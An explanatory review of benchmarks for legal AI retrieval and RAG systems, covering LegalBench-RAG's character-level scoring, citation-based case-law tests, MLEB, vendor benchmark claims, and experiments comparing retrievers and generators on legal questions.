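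Scoring answers also lets benchmark builders compare systems that search different collections. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has developed a language model called Thomson. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) describes a test in which Thomson searched the company's databases while competing models searched the web. No single list of reference passages could have covered both, so the company's experts instead wrote 53 research questions and listed what a good answer to each would contain. A language model judged how complete each answer was and whether the cited sources supported its claims.

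As that test shows, a benchmark can score both an answer and its sources. Vals AI (2025) likewise gave legal research products a separate score for authoritativeness, which covers an answer's citations.

These are strong arguments for judging a whole system by its final output, but they do not support using LegalBench to do this, because a bad search cannot lower a LegalBench score.

### What developers and lawyers still need to know

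Even when a system does its own searching, its answer score is little help in deciding what to fix. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and still answers 70 after its developer installs a new embedding model. The new model may be no better than the old one, which is a reason to try another. Or it may find more of the right clauses, but the generator interprets them incorrectly, which is a reason to work on the generator.

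Developers of legal products recognise the problem. Jake Heller, the head of Thomson Reuters' legal assistant CoCounsel, writes in the company's *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) that poor retrieval compromises the language model's performance, so the evaluation has to consider both. ZeroEntropy's *LegalBench-RAG, the First Open-Source Retrieval Benchmark for the Legal Domain* (2024) recommends separate scores for retrieval and generation. ZeroEntropy sells retrieval models, so it benefits from customers' attention to retrieval, but its advice agrees with Heller's.

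A developer can check the system's logs to see what the search returned, but someone then has to judge whether the right passage was there. This is much the same work as marking the passage in advance, except that a marked passage can be reused every time the system changes.

Lawyers need to know whether the cited source supports the answer. Thomson Reuters (2026) warns that a score built only on yes/no criteria can hide misplaced citations. Checking each claim against its citation, as in the 53-question test, would catch them, but it might not catch an incomplete search. For example, an answer can accurately describe the decision it cites even though a later court overruled that decision. A list of required points might expose the error, but only if the expert who wrote the list had thought of the later case.

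### How model scores become product claims

Companies can sensibly use LegalBench to screen models before testing them in a product. According to Heller, CoCounsel's team runs each significant new model through a range of legal tests, including LegalBench. Models that do well go into a trial version of CoCounsel, where the team tests them on tasks that attorneys have written to see whether the product has improved.

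The distinction is easier to miss in a product announcement. In July 2026, Hron and Schwarz published LegalBench scores for Thomson and three competitors:

| Model | LegalBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.832 |
| Thomson | 0.823 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.818 |

According to the same announcement, Thomson will become the default model for Tabular Analysis, a document-review feature of CoCounsel Legal, and will be added to other legal and tax products. Hron and Schwarz correctly attribute the 0.823 score to the model, but a law firm considering CoCounsel could mistake it for a measure of the product, whose searches LegalBench did not test. The table is also an uneven comparison of models, because Thomson used extra computation while answering and GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode.

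ZeroEntropy wrote in 2024 that legal AI companies mainly used LegalBench to assess their systems, but it gave no figures. Companies have also used other tests. In 2024, Paxton AI announced that its legal research product had achieved "94%+ accuracy" on a Stanford hallucination benchmark. Researchers had developed that benchmark for public language models such as ChatGPT, according to LawSites' *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024). Its questions include whether a case exists and which court decided it. These test a chatbot's memory, but a product with a case database can look up the answers.

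The headline figure also depends on whether declined questions are counted. Paxton AI reports that its tool answered 83.3% of 1,600 questions correctly, hallucinated on 5.3% and declined to answer 11.4%. The advertised accuracy of 94% (93.82% before rounding) leaves out the declined questions. Declining can be the right response, particularly to trick questions about dissents that no judge wrote, but a buyer could easily assume that the tool had answered 94% of all the questions correctly.

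In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha and colleagues criticise Paxton's claim for a different reason, describing the test as a very easy one about whether one case explicitly overruled another. That description does not match the eight types of question Paxton lists, so they may have meant a separate 94% result for Paxton's citator, a tool that tracks how later cases treat a decision. They are more convincing in their broader explanation that vendors have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their products, and that few buyers in the legal sector have the expertise to question the results.

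Disclosing a test's limitations helps only people who read past the headline. In 2026 the legal research company Descrybe promoted a new reasoning tool by claiming it outperformed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a bar exam benchmark. LawSites' *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) lists the test's limitations: all the questions were multiple-choice, the team that built the tool ran the test, and the test did not cover jurisdiction-specific research or citation accuracy.

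## Tests that score document retrieval alone

LegalBench uses clauses taken out of their contracts. A year later, Pipitone and Houir Alami built LegalBench-RAG by recording where each clause sits in its contract. The benchmark tests whether a search can find the clause there. No model writes an answer in this test, so the score depends only on the retriever.

### How clauses became search questions

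The documents come from four collections that legal experts had already annotated:

| Collection | Type of document | Documents | Characters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) | 95 | 1.0 million | 977 |
| CUAD | Commercial contracts | 462 | 25.8 million | 4,042 |
| MAUD | Merger agreements | 150 | 52.7 million | 1,676 |
| PrivacyQA | Privacy policies of consumer apps | 7 | 0.2 million | 194 |
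| Total | | 714 | 79.7 million | 6,889 |

Merger agreements make up two thirds of the text, and CUAD supplies more than half of the questions. Pipitone and Houir Alami give each of the four collections the same weight in the average score so that none dominates. They also made a smaller version, LegalBench-RAG-mini, which has 194 questions from each collection, 72 documents and 8.7 million characters. They used it for all their experiments.

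An annotation in the source data consists of a file name, a category such as "Irrevocable Or Perpetual License", and the text of a clause. Pipitone and Houir Alami searched the file for that text and noted the positions of its first and last characters. They wrote a question for each category by hand. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a short description of each document from its file name and its opening and closing paragraphs, which the two researchers checked. Each query consists of an instruction to consider the document with a given description, followed by the question for a category. The researchers dropped categories that the annotators had marked inconsistently and documents whose descriptions were too similar to tell apart.

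One of their examples is a software licence and maintenance agreement between Cardlytics, an advertising company, and Bank of America. In one passage, the supplier grants the bank a non-exclusive licence. The same contract appears in three forms:

| Dataset | What the reader or system receives | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD | The whole contract | The passage, in the category "Irrevocable Or Perpetual License" |
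| LegalBench | The passage, and a question about whether it grants a licence to the licensee and its affiliates | Yes |
| LegalBench-RAG | The corpus, a description of the contract, and the question "Are the licenses granted under this contract nontransferable?" | Characters 44,579 to 45,211 of the contract's file |

The three forms concern different things: whether the licence is permanent, whether it covers affiliates and whether the bank can transfer it. All three labels may be right, because a clause can belong to several CUAD categories. But a reader would expect the example to follow a single annotation from one format to the next, and it does not.

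For Cardlytics, the LegalBench-RAG answer key gives only the location of 632 characters in a corpus of almost 80 million. This weakens Butler and Butler's objection that the benchmark's questions, like those in LegalBench, are simple yes/no tasks. A system that always guessed "yes" would gain nothing here, because it would still have to find the right text.

### Scoring by character position

The program that Pipitone and Houir Alami released with the benchmark calculates precision and recall from characters instead of chunks. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, describe the two measures in words that amount to these formulas:

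$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{marked characters retrieved}}{\text{all characters retrieved}}$$

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{marked characters retrieved}}{\text{all marked characters}}$$

With chunks of 500 characters, a cut at character 45,000 splits the Cardlytics passage in two. The scores then depend on which chunks the retriever returns:

| Text returned | Marked characters in it | Precision | Recall |
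|---|---|---|---|
| Characters 44,500 to 45,000 | 421 | 421/500 = 84% | 421/632 = 67% |
| Characters 45,000 to 45,500 | 211 | 211/500 = 42% | 211/632 = 33% |
| Both of these chunks | 632 | 632/1,000 = 63% | 100% |
| Both, plus 62 unrelated chunks | 632 | 632/32,000 = 2% | 100% |

Counting characters allows comparison between systems that divide documents differently. Suppose another system uses chunks of 8,192 characters and returns one that contains the whole 632-character passage. If the test counted chunks, its precision would be 100%. Counted in characters, its precision is 632/8,192, or about 8%, which reflects that the generator would receive thirteen times as much text as it needed. Pipitone and Houir Alami want to reward short results because long ones cost more to process and, they argue, make a model more likely to forget or invent things. Lawyers can also check a short passage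 more quickly.

The last row of the table shows why precision on this benchmark looks so poor. When a search returns 64 chunks of 500 characters, even perfect results could not exceed 2% precision for the Cardlytics question. A reported precision of 1.5% at 64 results is therefore much less bad than it sounds, and is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the marked passages.

Character scoring also penalises text that a lawyer might want. A retriever that returns a whole section, including the conditions attached to a clause, loses precision for every character outside the annotators' marks. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, argue that a generator works better with the complete provision, and treat recall as the more important measure. Favouring recall is reasonable for a clause with exceptions, but a retriever can then easily raise its main score by returning more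 text.

### The 2024 results

Pipitone and Houir Alami tested two ways of splitting documents, both with an OpenAI embedding model. One splits every 500 characters, and the other, a recursive splitter, keeps paragraphs, sentences and words together where possible. They ran each with and without a general-purpose reranker from Cohere. They concluded that the recursive splitter without the reranker gave the highest precision and recall.

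Their own figures suggest a different winner. The table below gives averages over the four collections, in percent. Their printed average for the fixed cuts does not match the four results printed above it, so the second row gives a recalculated average.

| Method | Precision@1 | Precision@8 | Recall@1 | Recall@8 | Recall@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cuts, as printed | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 34.5 | 76.4 |
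| Fixed cuts, recalculated | 9.2 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 31.9 | 63.5 |
| Recursive splitter | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 26.3 | 62.2 |
| Recursive splitter and reranker | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 24.3 | 61.1 |

The printed precision of 2.4% cannot be right under any weighting of the four collections, because the lowest precision among them is 3.4%. After the correction, fixed-size chunks score higher than the recursive splitter's chunks on both precision and recall at all seven values of k from 1 to 64. The reranker also did less harm than Pipitone and Houir Alami suggest. It lowered recall by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points, but raised precision at every k above 1.

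The table has no row for fixed cuts with the reranker because the published figures for that combination are almost certainly a copying error. Of the 70 figures, 63 are identical to those for the recursive splitter without a reranker, and six of the other seven differ by 0.01.

The other mistakes are smaller. Pipitone and Houir Alami give the number of questions as 6,858 in some places and 6,889 in others, because they count either 946 or 977 questions for ContractNLI. They give the average document length as 443,242 characters, but this is the sum of the four collections' averages, and the true average is about 112,000. They also describe PrivacyQA as the easiest collection for every method, although with fixed cuts ContractNLI has higher scores at every k.

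In November 2024, ZeroEntropy, the company where both researchers work, repeated the figure of 6,858 and the claim that the reranker hurts legal search, without mentioning any correction. Singh and colleagues were still comparing their system with the printed averages in October 2026. The mistakes affect the conclusions about methods but not the marked positions, which anyone can download and use to rerun the comparison.

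Merger agreements had by far the lowest scores. With the recursive splitter, 64 results contained 28% of the marked text, compared with 84% for privacy policies. Pipitone and Houir Alami attribute this to technical legal jargon. Length is at least as plausible an explanation. The average merger agreement in the mini version fills about 790 chunks of 500 characters, and the average privacy policy fills about 50, so even within the right document the retriever has about sixteen times as many chunks to choose from.

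Document length cannot explain the results for NDAs. In the mini version, NDAs average about 10,000 characters, or roughly 20 chunks, so 64 results could hold three complete agreements. A search that only identified the right NDA could have returned all of it and scored 100% recall. Search with the recursive splitter reached 62%, so many of its results must have come from the wrong documents.

### Retrieving from the wrong contract

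Reuter and colleagues measured document-level retrieval mismatch, the share of retrieved chunks that come from a document other than the one containing the marked text. On NDAs, in a pool of 362 documents, a standard system had a mismatch rate of over 95%.

For long lists of results, part of this is again arithmetic. If an NDA has about 20 chunks and the system returns 64, at least two thirds of the results must come from other documents. But the top result was often wrong too. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether an NDA from a company called Evelozcity lets the receiving party independently develop information similar to the confidential information. The NDA allows this in an exception marked (d), but the system's first result was the heading of an NDA from a different company, ROI Corporation.

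The retriever makes this mistake even though the query names Evelozcity, because it compares the query with one chunk at a time. The chunk with exception (d) never mentions Evelozcity. It refers to "the Recipient", as such clauses do in many other NDAs, so nothing in the chunk shows which agreement it came from.

Reuter and colleagues restored the missing information by having a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, then attaching the summary to the front of each of its chunks before the embedding model processed them. For the Evelozcity agreement, the summary names the company and describes the document as an NDA protecting information shared at a meeting. With the summaries added, the first result was exception (d). It scored 97% precision but only 50% recall, because the annotators had also marked the words that introduce the exception. Those words state that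 the recipient's obligations do not apply, so a generator that received only (d) would have to infer what the exception was for.

Across all four collections, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch rate and improved precision and recall. They require only one extra language model call per document. With 500-character chunks, the mismatch rate still averaged 19% over seven values of k, which is high for a lawyer because almost one result in five would come from the wrong contract.

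Two legal experts then helped to write better instructions for the summaries. The new summaries listed the features that distinguish one NDA from another, such as the parties, the type of secret, the duration and the governing law. A lawyer would find them more useful, but they did not improve the search overall. In the Evelozcity example, the system found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph instead of the exception. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a dense summary may obscure the chunk's own content when the embedding model compresses both into one list of numbers, though they have not tested this.

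Adding BM25 keyword search gave a similar result. When it had three quarters of the weight, the mismatch rate fell slightly, from 19.3% to 18.2%, but recall fell from 41.8% to 36.6%. Keywords matched the names in the summaries, which helped find the right document, but they were less useful for finding the right passage within it.

### Results from 2026

Newer systems report much higher scores on the same 776 questions of LegalBench-RAG-mini. The figures below are for eight results per question:

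| System | When a passage counts as found | Recall@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipitone and Houir Alami, fixed cuts (recalculated) | Character by character | 31.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | Character by character | 48.2% |
| Gaikwad and colleagues | As soon as a result overlaps it | 97.2% |

Singh and colleagues cut documents at section boundaries and split a section only if it is very long. They label each chunk with its place in the document and add short summaries of any provisions it refers to. The system combines an embedding model with BM25. Its recall is 48.2%, about twice the 23.6% of their best baseline, which uses the recursive splitter. They attribute the gain to how they cut the documents.

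Most of the gain appears to come from returning more text. The method keeps sections of up to about 3,000 characters whole, so eight of its results can be much longer than eight of the baseline's. The precision figures help correct for this, because two systems with the same precision and nearly the same recall must have returned roughly the same amount of text.

| Singh and colleagues' system | Precision | Recall | Baseline | Precision | Recall |
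|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 results | 3.9% | 24.9% | 8 results | 3.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 results | 2.9% | 36.6% | 16 results | 2.9% | 33.9% |
| 8 results | 2.1% | 48.2% | 32 results | 1.9% | 43.6% |
| 16 results | 1.3% | 57.0% | 64 results | 1.2% | 51.3% |

For similar amounts of text, the new method is ahead by one to six points rather than 25, a much smaller improvement than a doubling of recall.

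Singh and colleagues also claim to beat the published state of the art by 83%. That figure compares their system with the recursive splitter, which scored 26.3%. But their comparison also includes the 34.5% that Pipitone and Houir Alami reported for fixed cuts, which their system beats by 40%. They did not test the summary method of Reuter and colleagues, which may be a stronger competitor. Over almost the same seven values of k, that method averaged 42% recall and 11% precision, compared with 45% and 2% for Singh and colleagues' system. This comparison is rough because the two teams searched different pools of documents.

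Singh and colleagues also misreport the effect of the Cohere reranker. They say it cut recall at 64 results from 61.06% to 47.54%, but both figures were measured with the reranker, the first for 64 chunks and the second for 32. In describing a check of their own questions on Indian statutes, they left the placeholder "X/100" where the agreement rate between annotators should be.

Their case for cutting at section boundaries is stronger for statutes, which have clearer sections than contracts. On 501 questions about India's Code of Criminal Procedure, the right section was among the first five results 80% of the time, compared with 56% for the best baseline. Some of these questions mention section numbers, and the new chunks begin with the section number, which makes those questions easier to match. A better test uses 3,730 questions on Thai financial law that other researchers had written.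 On those, the figure was 86%, compared with 59% for fixed-size chunks. Almost 30% of the Thai sections are too long to fit in one of those fixed-size chunks.

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, from a system built to help the public find and ask questions about laws on AI. A language model checks the results of each search and can request another, up to four rounds in all. On LegalBench-RAG-mini, recall was 97.2% with eight results and 99.1% with fifteen.

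Gaikwad and colleagues calculated these figures with a much more generous rule, which counts a marked passage as found if a result shares even one non-space character with it. If the retriever returned only the second of the two Cardlytics chunks, their rule would give full recall, whereas character scoring gives 33%. Comparing the 97% with the 48% therefore doesn't show which system searches better. The design may also suit this benchmark unusually well, because the system can run a separate search within a document that a question names, and every question in LegalBench-RAG describes its document.

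Gaikwad and colleagues explain that their precision of 11.1%, which looks low, is close to the maximum possible. The 776 questions have 1,307 marked passages, an average of 1.68 each. The system returns fifteen results per question, or 11,640 in total, so precision cannot exceed 1,307/11,640, or 11.2%.

Advertised scores can be even harder to interpret. ZeroEntropy claims 87.47% nDCG@10 "on LegalBench" for its retrieval models. LegalBench has no corpus to search, so the number must come from another dataset, perhaps one with a similar name. A law firm could easily mistake this number for a legal reasoning score.

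### What the contract questions leave out

Every question in LegalBench-RAG describes its document, and the answer is always in a single document. The benchmark therefore resembles the work of a lawyer who already knows which contract to look at. In practice, such a lawyer would often open the contract and search there. A company's lawyers are more likely to need to search the whole collection when they do not know which contracts matter, for example to find every agreement that a merger would terminate. The benchmark has no such questions, which Pipitone and Houir Alami list among its limitations.

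The questions also never concern a missing clause, because each one starts from an annotation of a passage in the contract. Contract reviewers often need to establish that a contract has no right of first refusal or no limit on liability. A retriever will still return its k best chunks when the clause is missing, and LegalBench-RAG cannot test whether the system would recognise that none of them is relevant.

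Even among contracts, retrieval results for one type may not carry over to another. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, ran its own retrieval test and reports in *BigLaw Bench Retrieval* that the performance of conventional systems varied dramatically between merger agreements and stock purchase agreements, which lawyers would consider fairly similar. Harvey also reports that its own product performed better than these systems, but the difference between document types does not depend on that comparison.

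To test the step that LegalBench-RAG omits, Gaikwad and colleagues had the language model GPT-6.1-Sol generate 360 questions about bills and policies, mostly from the United States. In 120 of them, the system has to find the relevant bills itself. Recall with fifteen results was 83.0%, compared with 80.5% for a single search combining BM25 and an embedding model, and 72.9% for BM25 alone.

They say the drop from 99.1% to 83.0% is consistent with the extra difficulty of finding the right documents. That is probably part of the reason, but the two tests also differ in how many passages there are to find. The new questions have about 15 marked passages on average, and the system returns at most 15, so recall on a question with 30 marked passages can't exceed 50%.

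### Using citations as labels

Tests of case-law search need a different source of labels, because no annotator can read a million decisions for each question. Many builders use citations. If a judge cited an earlier case, they count that case as relevant and remove the need for an annotator. Zhao and colleagues compare three such tests:

| Test | Country | What the system receives | What it has to find | Documents | Queries |
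|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE | Canada | A full court decision | The decisions it cites | 1,470 | 400 |
| CLERC | United States | A block of text from a decision | The decisions cited there | 1.8 million | 105,000 |
| LePaRD | United States | The text before a quotation | The decision quoted | 1 million | 4.3 million |

In one LegalBench task, the model reads a sentence from a judgment and must name the cited case from memory. CLERC turns this into a search task by supplying a collection of decisions. The automatic labels also allow very large tests. LePaRD has about 8,000 times as many queries as the benchmark Zhao and colleagues built with law students.

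AILA, a test based on cases from India's Supreme Court, gives the system the facts of a case. The right answers are the earlier cases and statutes that the lawyers cited in arguing it. AILA's builders said they relied on these citations because hiring legal experts to find the relevant material would have taken too much money and time. Butler and Butler object that a citation does not show what a case was cited for.

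Butler and Butler illustrate the problem with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. Courts around the world still cite the case for its principles on negligence, in disputes with unrelated facts. A retriever that compares the facts of a new dispute with those of *Donoghue* has no basis for connecting them. If the benchmark labels *Donoghue* as relevant, the retriever loses marks for missing a link that is not in the text it received.

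The objection is convincing for AILA, where the query consists of facts. It is weaker for CLERC and LePaRD, because the text around a citation usually states the legal point the case supports. For example, a retriever has a fair chance of finding *Donoghue* from a passage on the duty of care manufacturers owe consumers.

Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to all of these tests. A lawyer doing research starts with a client's problem, often described in ordinary language, rather than a paragraph from a finished judgment with one citation missing. A system that is good at completing judgments may be poor at interpreting such a description. In one of their questions, someone asks what happens to an ex-partner who keeps coming into their house. Two systems returned a murder case in which police had entered a suspect's trailer without permission. Both involve unwanted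 entry into a home, but they raise different legal issues.

Citations also violate the completeness assumption, because a judge cites only a few of the cases that support a settled rule. Zhao and colleagues' labels do not come from citations, but they are incomplete too. After legal experts reviewed the results of four systems for 30 questions, Zhao and colleagues expanded the list of right answers to include every decision the experts judged relevant.

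The systems' nDCG scores rose substantially, because decisions near the top of their results now counted as relevant. Recall fell for most of them, because they had missed many of the newly approved decisions. Suppose a system finds one of the two decisions originally listed as relevant, for a recall of 50%. The experts then approve three more, of which this system had found one and its competitors the other two. The system has now found two of five, so its recall drops to 40%, even though its search has not changed.

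Only one pair of the four systems switched places on each measure. Incomplete labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between retrievers, even though they produce inaccurate scores for each one. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it comes from only four systems and 30 questions.

### The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark

Poor labels spread when other researchers reuse a dataset. AILA is part of the legal section of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a general collection of tests that developers use to compare embedding models. Butler and Butler helped create an alternative, the Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB), released in October 2025. Its ten datasets contain cases, legislation, regulatory guidance and contracts from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia, Ireland and Singapore. Butler and Butler call it the largest and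 most diverse open-source benchmark for legal retrieval models.

MLEB covers far more kinds of law than LegalBench-RAG but tests less of the system. It compares embedding models, while a legal product's search also depends on how the builder splits the documents, whether a reranker reorders the results and how many results reach the generator. MLEB would not show the differences between splitting documents at fixed lengths, splitting them at section boundaries and adding summaries.

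The builders also have a commercial interest in the results, since their company, Isaacus, sells the embedding model Kanon 2. On Legal RAG Bench, another of the company's tests, Kanon 2 found the marked passage over 30 percentage points more often than its competitors from Google and OpenAI. In an independent comparison, Zhao and colleagues chose embedding models for their high rankings on MLEB and tested them on Canadian case law with several search methods and chunk sizes. In its best configuration, Kanon 2 found 41% of the marked decisions in the first ten results, level with the openly available Qwen model and behind Gemini Embedding 2 with 46%. Kanon 2 generally did slightly worse than the others, although it is the only one built for law.

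This does not prove that MLEB is biased. The Canadian test uses questions in everyday language and scores whole decisions instead of passages, and a model can be better at one kind of search than another. But a high rank on MLEB, or on any single benchmark, is not enough to predict which embedding model will work best on a different collection.

### Earlier tests of legal search

Pipitone and Houir Alami call LegalBench-RAG the first benchmark designed for the retrieval step of legal RAG systems, which may be true. They also call it the first publicly available legal benchmark focused on retrieval, but there were earlier ones. BSARD, published in 2022, contains 1,108 questions that people in Belgium had sent to a nonprofit legal service. Lawyers marked the relevant articles in a collection of 22,600. A Chinese dataset, EQUALS, followed in 2023 with 6,914 questions from online forums. COLIEE's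 case-law task is also older than LegalBench-RAG.

Researchers had been measuring legal search for decades before that. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of lawyers preparing the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers searched a database of about 40,000 documents (some 350,000 pages). They wanted to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and kept revising their searches with the help of paralegals until they believed they had. To estimate what was missing, Blair and Maron had the lawyers also judge samples of the documents their searches had not returned.

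The searches had found only about 20% of the relevant documents. Precision was around 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was useful, and they could not tell from the results how much was missing. One difficulty was that many people writing about the accident at issue in the lawsuit had called it an "incident" or a "situation", so a search for "accident" missed their letters.

The TREC Legal Track continued this work from 2006 to 2011. TREC is a series of public search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the legal track simulated the exchange of evidence before a trial. One of its collections had almost seven million documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The organisers compared many search methods with the usual practice, in which the two sides negotiate a list of keywords joined by "and", "or" and "not". In 2007, the negotiated searches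 found on average only 22% of the documents that the organisers estimated to be relevant.

Both estimates relied on sampling because nobody could read the whole collection. LegalBench-RAG avoids that problem by naming a contract in every question, so annotators need to mark only one document. As a result, it cannot measure the failure that Blair and Maron discovered, in which a lawyer searches a large collection, finds plenty of relevant documents and does not realise that the search missed even more.

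## Experiments that change the retriever and the generator separately

To measure how much a better search would improve the answers, which a retrieval score does not show, researchers run a whole system several times, changing only the retriever or only the generator each time. They can also give the generator the reference documents instead of search results. This set-up, called the oracle condition, shows how well the generator would do if the search were perfect.

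Five teams have run such experiments on legal questions. Earlier sections introduced the benchmarks that four of them built. The fifth team's paper, *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025), uses 1,039 complaints about tax and finance that Korean citizens had sent to the government, with officials' replies as the reference answers.

| Study | Questions | Corpus | Retrievers | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
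| Zheng and colleagues | 3,010 from US bar exams and 6,853 on state housing law | About 860,000 passages, mostly case law, and 1.8 million passages of statutes | 5 | 3 |
| Butler and Butler | 100 on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia | 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal law | 3 | 2 |
| Kim and Lee | 1,039 complaints | 41,389 chunks of Korean statutes and decrees | 3, each with 2 rerankers | 2 |
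| Zhao and colleagues | 532 on Canadian case law | 1,117 documents, mostly court decisions | 46 configurations, 3 of them with a generator | 3 |
| Das and colleagues | 317 on two laws | The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French | 2 | 4 |

### Answers with and without the right passage

Zheng and colleagues compared how models answered with no passage, with a retrieved passage and with the marked passage. The bar exam questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The housing questions are yes/no.

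| Questions | Generator | No passage | Retrieved passage | Marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 41.3% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam | GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | Not tested | 68.8% |
| Housing law | Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Housing law | GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

Giving the model the marked passage raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points on the bar exam and by 16 to 30 points on housing law. With GPT-4o-mini, search produced almost four fifths of the possible gain on housing law, but only half a point of a possible 13 on the bar exam. The retriever in all these runs was E5-Mistral, an openly available embedding model. In its basic form, its first ten results included a marked passage for 65% of the housing questions and 15% of the bar exam questions. The housing search was easier because it covered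 only the relevant state's statutes.

However, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B could make most of their gain on housing law without search. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write down the legal issue in each question and the rules that might apply, without looking anything up, and gave this text to the generator in place of a statute. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.2% without a passage, no better than tossing a coin, and 68.5% with the GPT-3.5 text. That is a gain of 20 points, compared with 23.5 from search. Llama 3 8B scored 70.2% with the GPT-3.5 text, practically the same as with a retrieved statute. One possible explanation is that these models do badly on a bare question, and any text on the right topic helps them.

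The same method slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the bar exam, from 49.7% to 47.9%. In one question, a woman sues a newspaper for invading her privacy by publishing true statements about her birth. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the claim as public disclosure of private facts, but suggested that truth could be a defence, which is wrong according to the marked passage. Text like this can help a search because it contains the right legal terms, but it can also mislead a model that relies on it for the answer.

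Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with long answers. They split each answer into individual claims and defined accuracy as the share of claims that the reference answer supports.

| Generator | Oracle condition | Real search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 43.3% | 14.8 points |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 62.8% | 49.1% | 13.7 points |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 57.9% | 42.0% | 15.9 points |

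These differences probably overstate the harm that bad search did. The legal experts chose the relevant decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a reference answer from them, and the experts checked and edited the draft. An answer based on other, equally good decisions would match the reference less well, even if a lawyer would accept it. The retriever also changed between the two conditions. In the oracle condition, a Qwen embedding model picked chunks from the marked decisions for all three generators, while in the real search each generator used a retriever from its own model family.

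When Zhao and colleagues examined 25 of Qwen's unsupported claims, they judged 80% of them too detailed or irrelevant, and only 8% hallucinated. The oracle scores therefore don't mean that models get 40% of the law wrong when they have the right decisions. Reference answers averaged about 3,900 characters, compared with 6,100 for Gemma's, 11,600 for Gemini's and 14,700 for Qwen's. Gemma may have scored highest partly because its answers were the shortest of the three models'.

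### Which part makes more difference

Butler and Butler paired each embedding model they tested with every generator. According to their published code, each system retrieved five passages per question.

| Embedding model | Marked passage found | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
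| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Average correctness ranged from 74% to 94% across the embedding models, but only from 80.7% with GPT-5.2 as the generator to 82.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Butler and Butler conclude that the embedding model "dominates" legal RAG performance. In their statistical tests, the embedding model had a clear effect on correctness, and the generator had no detectable effect.

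The conclusion depends on Kanon 2, which Butler and Butler's own company makes. Without it, the two remaining embedding models differ by 2.5 points on average and the two generators by 1.5 points, and neither gap means much with 100 questions. The experiment shows that Kanon 2 did far better than two competitors on this test, but not that embedding models generally matter more than generators. The generators were also similar, since both were leading models in early 2026. The example settings in Butler and Butler's code turn off GPT-5.2's reasoning when it writes answers, so the results may not reflect its full ability.

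The choice of generator did affect groundedness. With the OpenAI and Google embedding models, the retrieved passages supported 96% and 92% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but only 87% and 82% of GPT-5.2's. With Kanon 2, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 97% to 95%. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is more likely to invent facts when the passages are irrelevant. A developer who compared the two generators using only a good retriever would have missed this difference.

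Das and colleagues got the opposite result on the GDPR. They scored answers claim by claim. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the answer. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Generator | F1 with BM25 | F1 with E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% | 50.0% |
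| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.2% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 56.8% | 60.7% |

In Das and colleagues' experiments, changing the retriever moved F1 by at most 4.3 points, while changing the generator moved it by almost 13. These results differ from those of Legal RAG Bench largely because the studies chose different models. Das and colleagues compared generators of very different strength, from a small open model to GPT-5, whereas Butler and Butler compared two strong generators and included one retriever that found far more than the others. A part of the system will appear important if the test includes both good and bad versions of it, so these experiments cannot show what percentage of answer quality depends on retrieval in general.

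F1 also doesn't show that switching from BM25 to E5-Mistral made GPT-5's answers less complete but more precise. Their coverage of the reference claims fell from 78% to 69%, while their precision rose from 50% to 60%. Das and colleagues prefer the more precise answers for legal use because users can find missing details with another search. This is debatable, since a user who does not know that an exception exists has no reason to search for it.

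### Assigning blame for a wrong answer

Butler and Butler sort errors with a rule that checks groundedness first, then correctness, then whether the search found the marked passage.

| Retrieved passages support the answer | Answer is correct | Marked passage | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Found or missed | Hallucination |
| Yes | No | Missed | Retrieval error |
| Yes | No | Found | Reasoning error |
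| Yes | Yes | Found or missed | No error |

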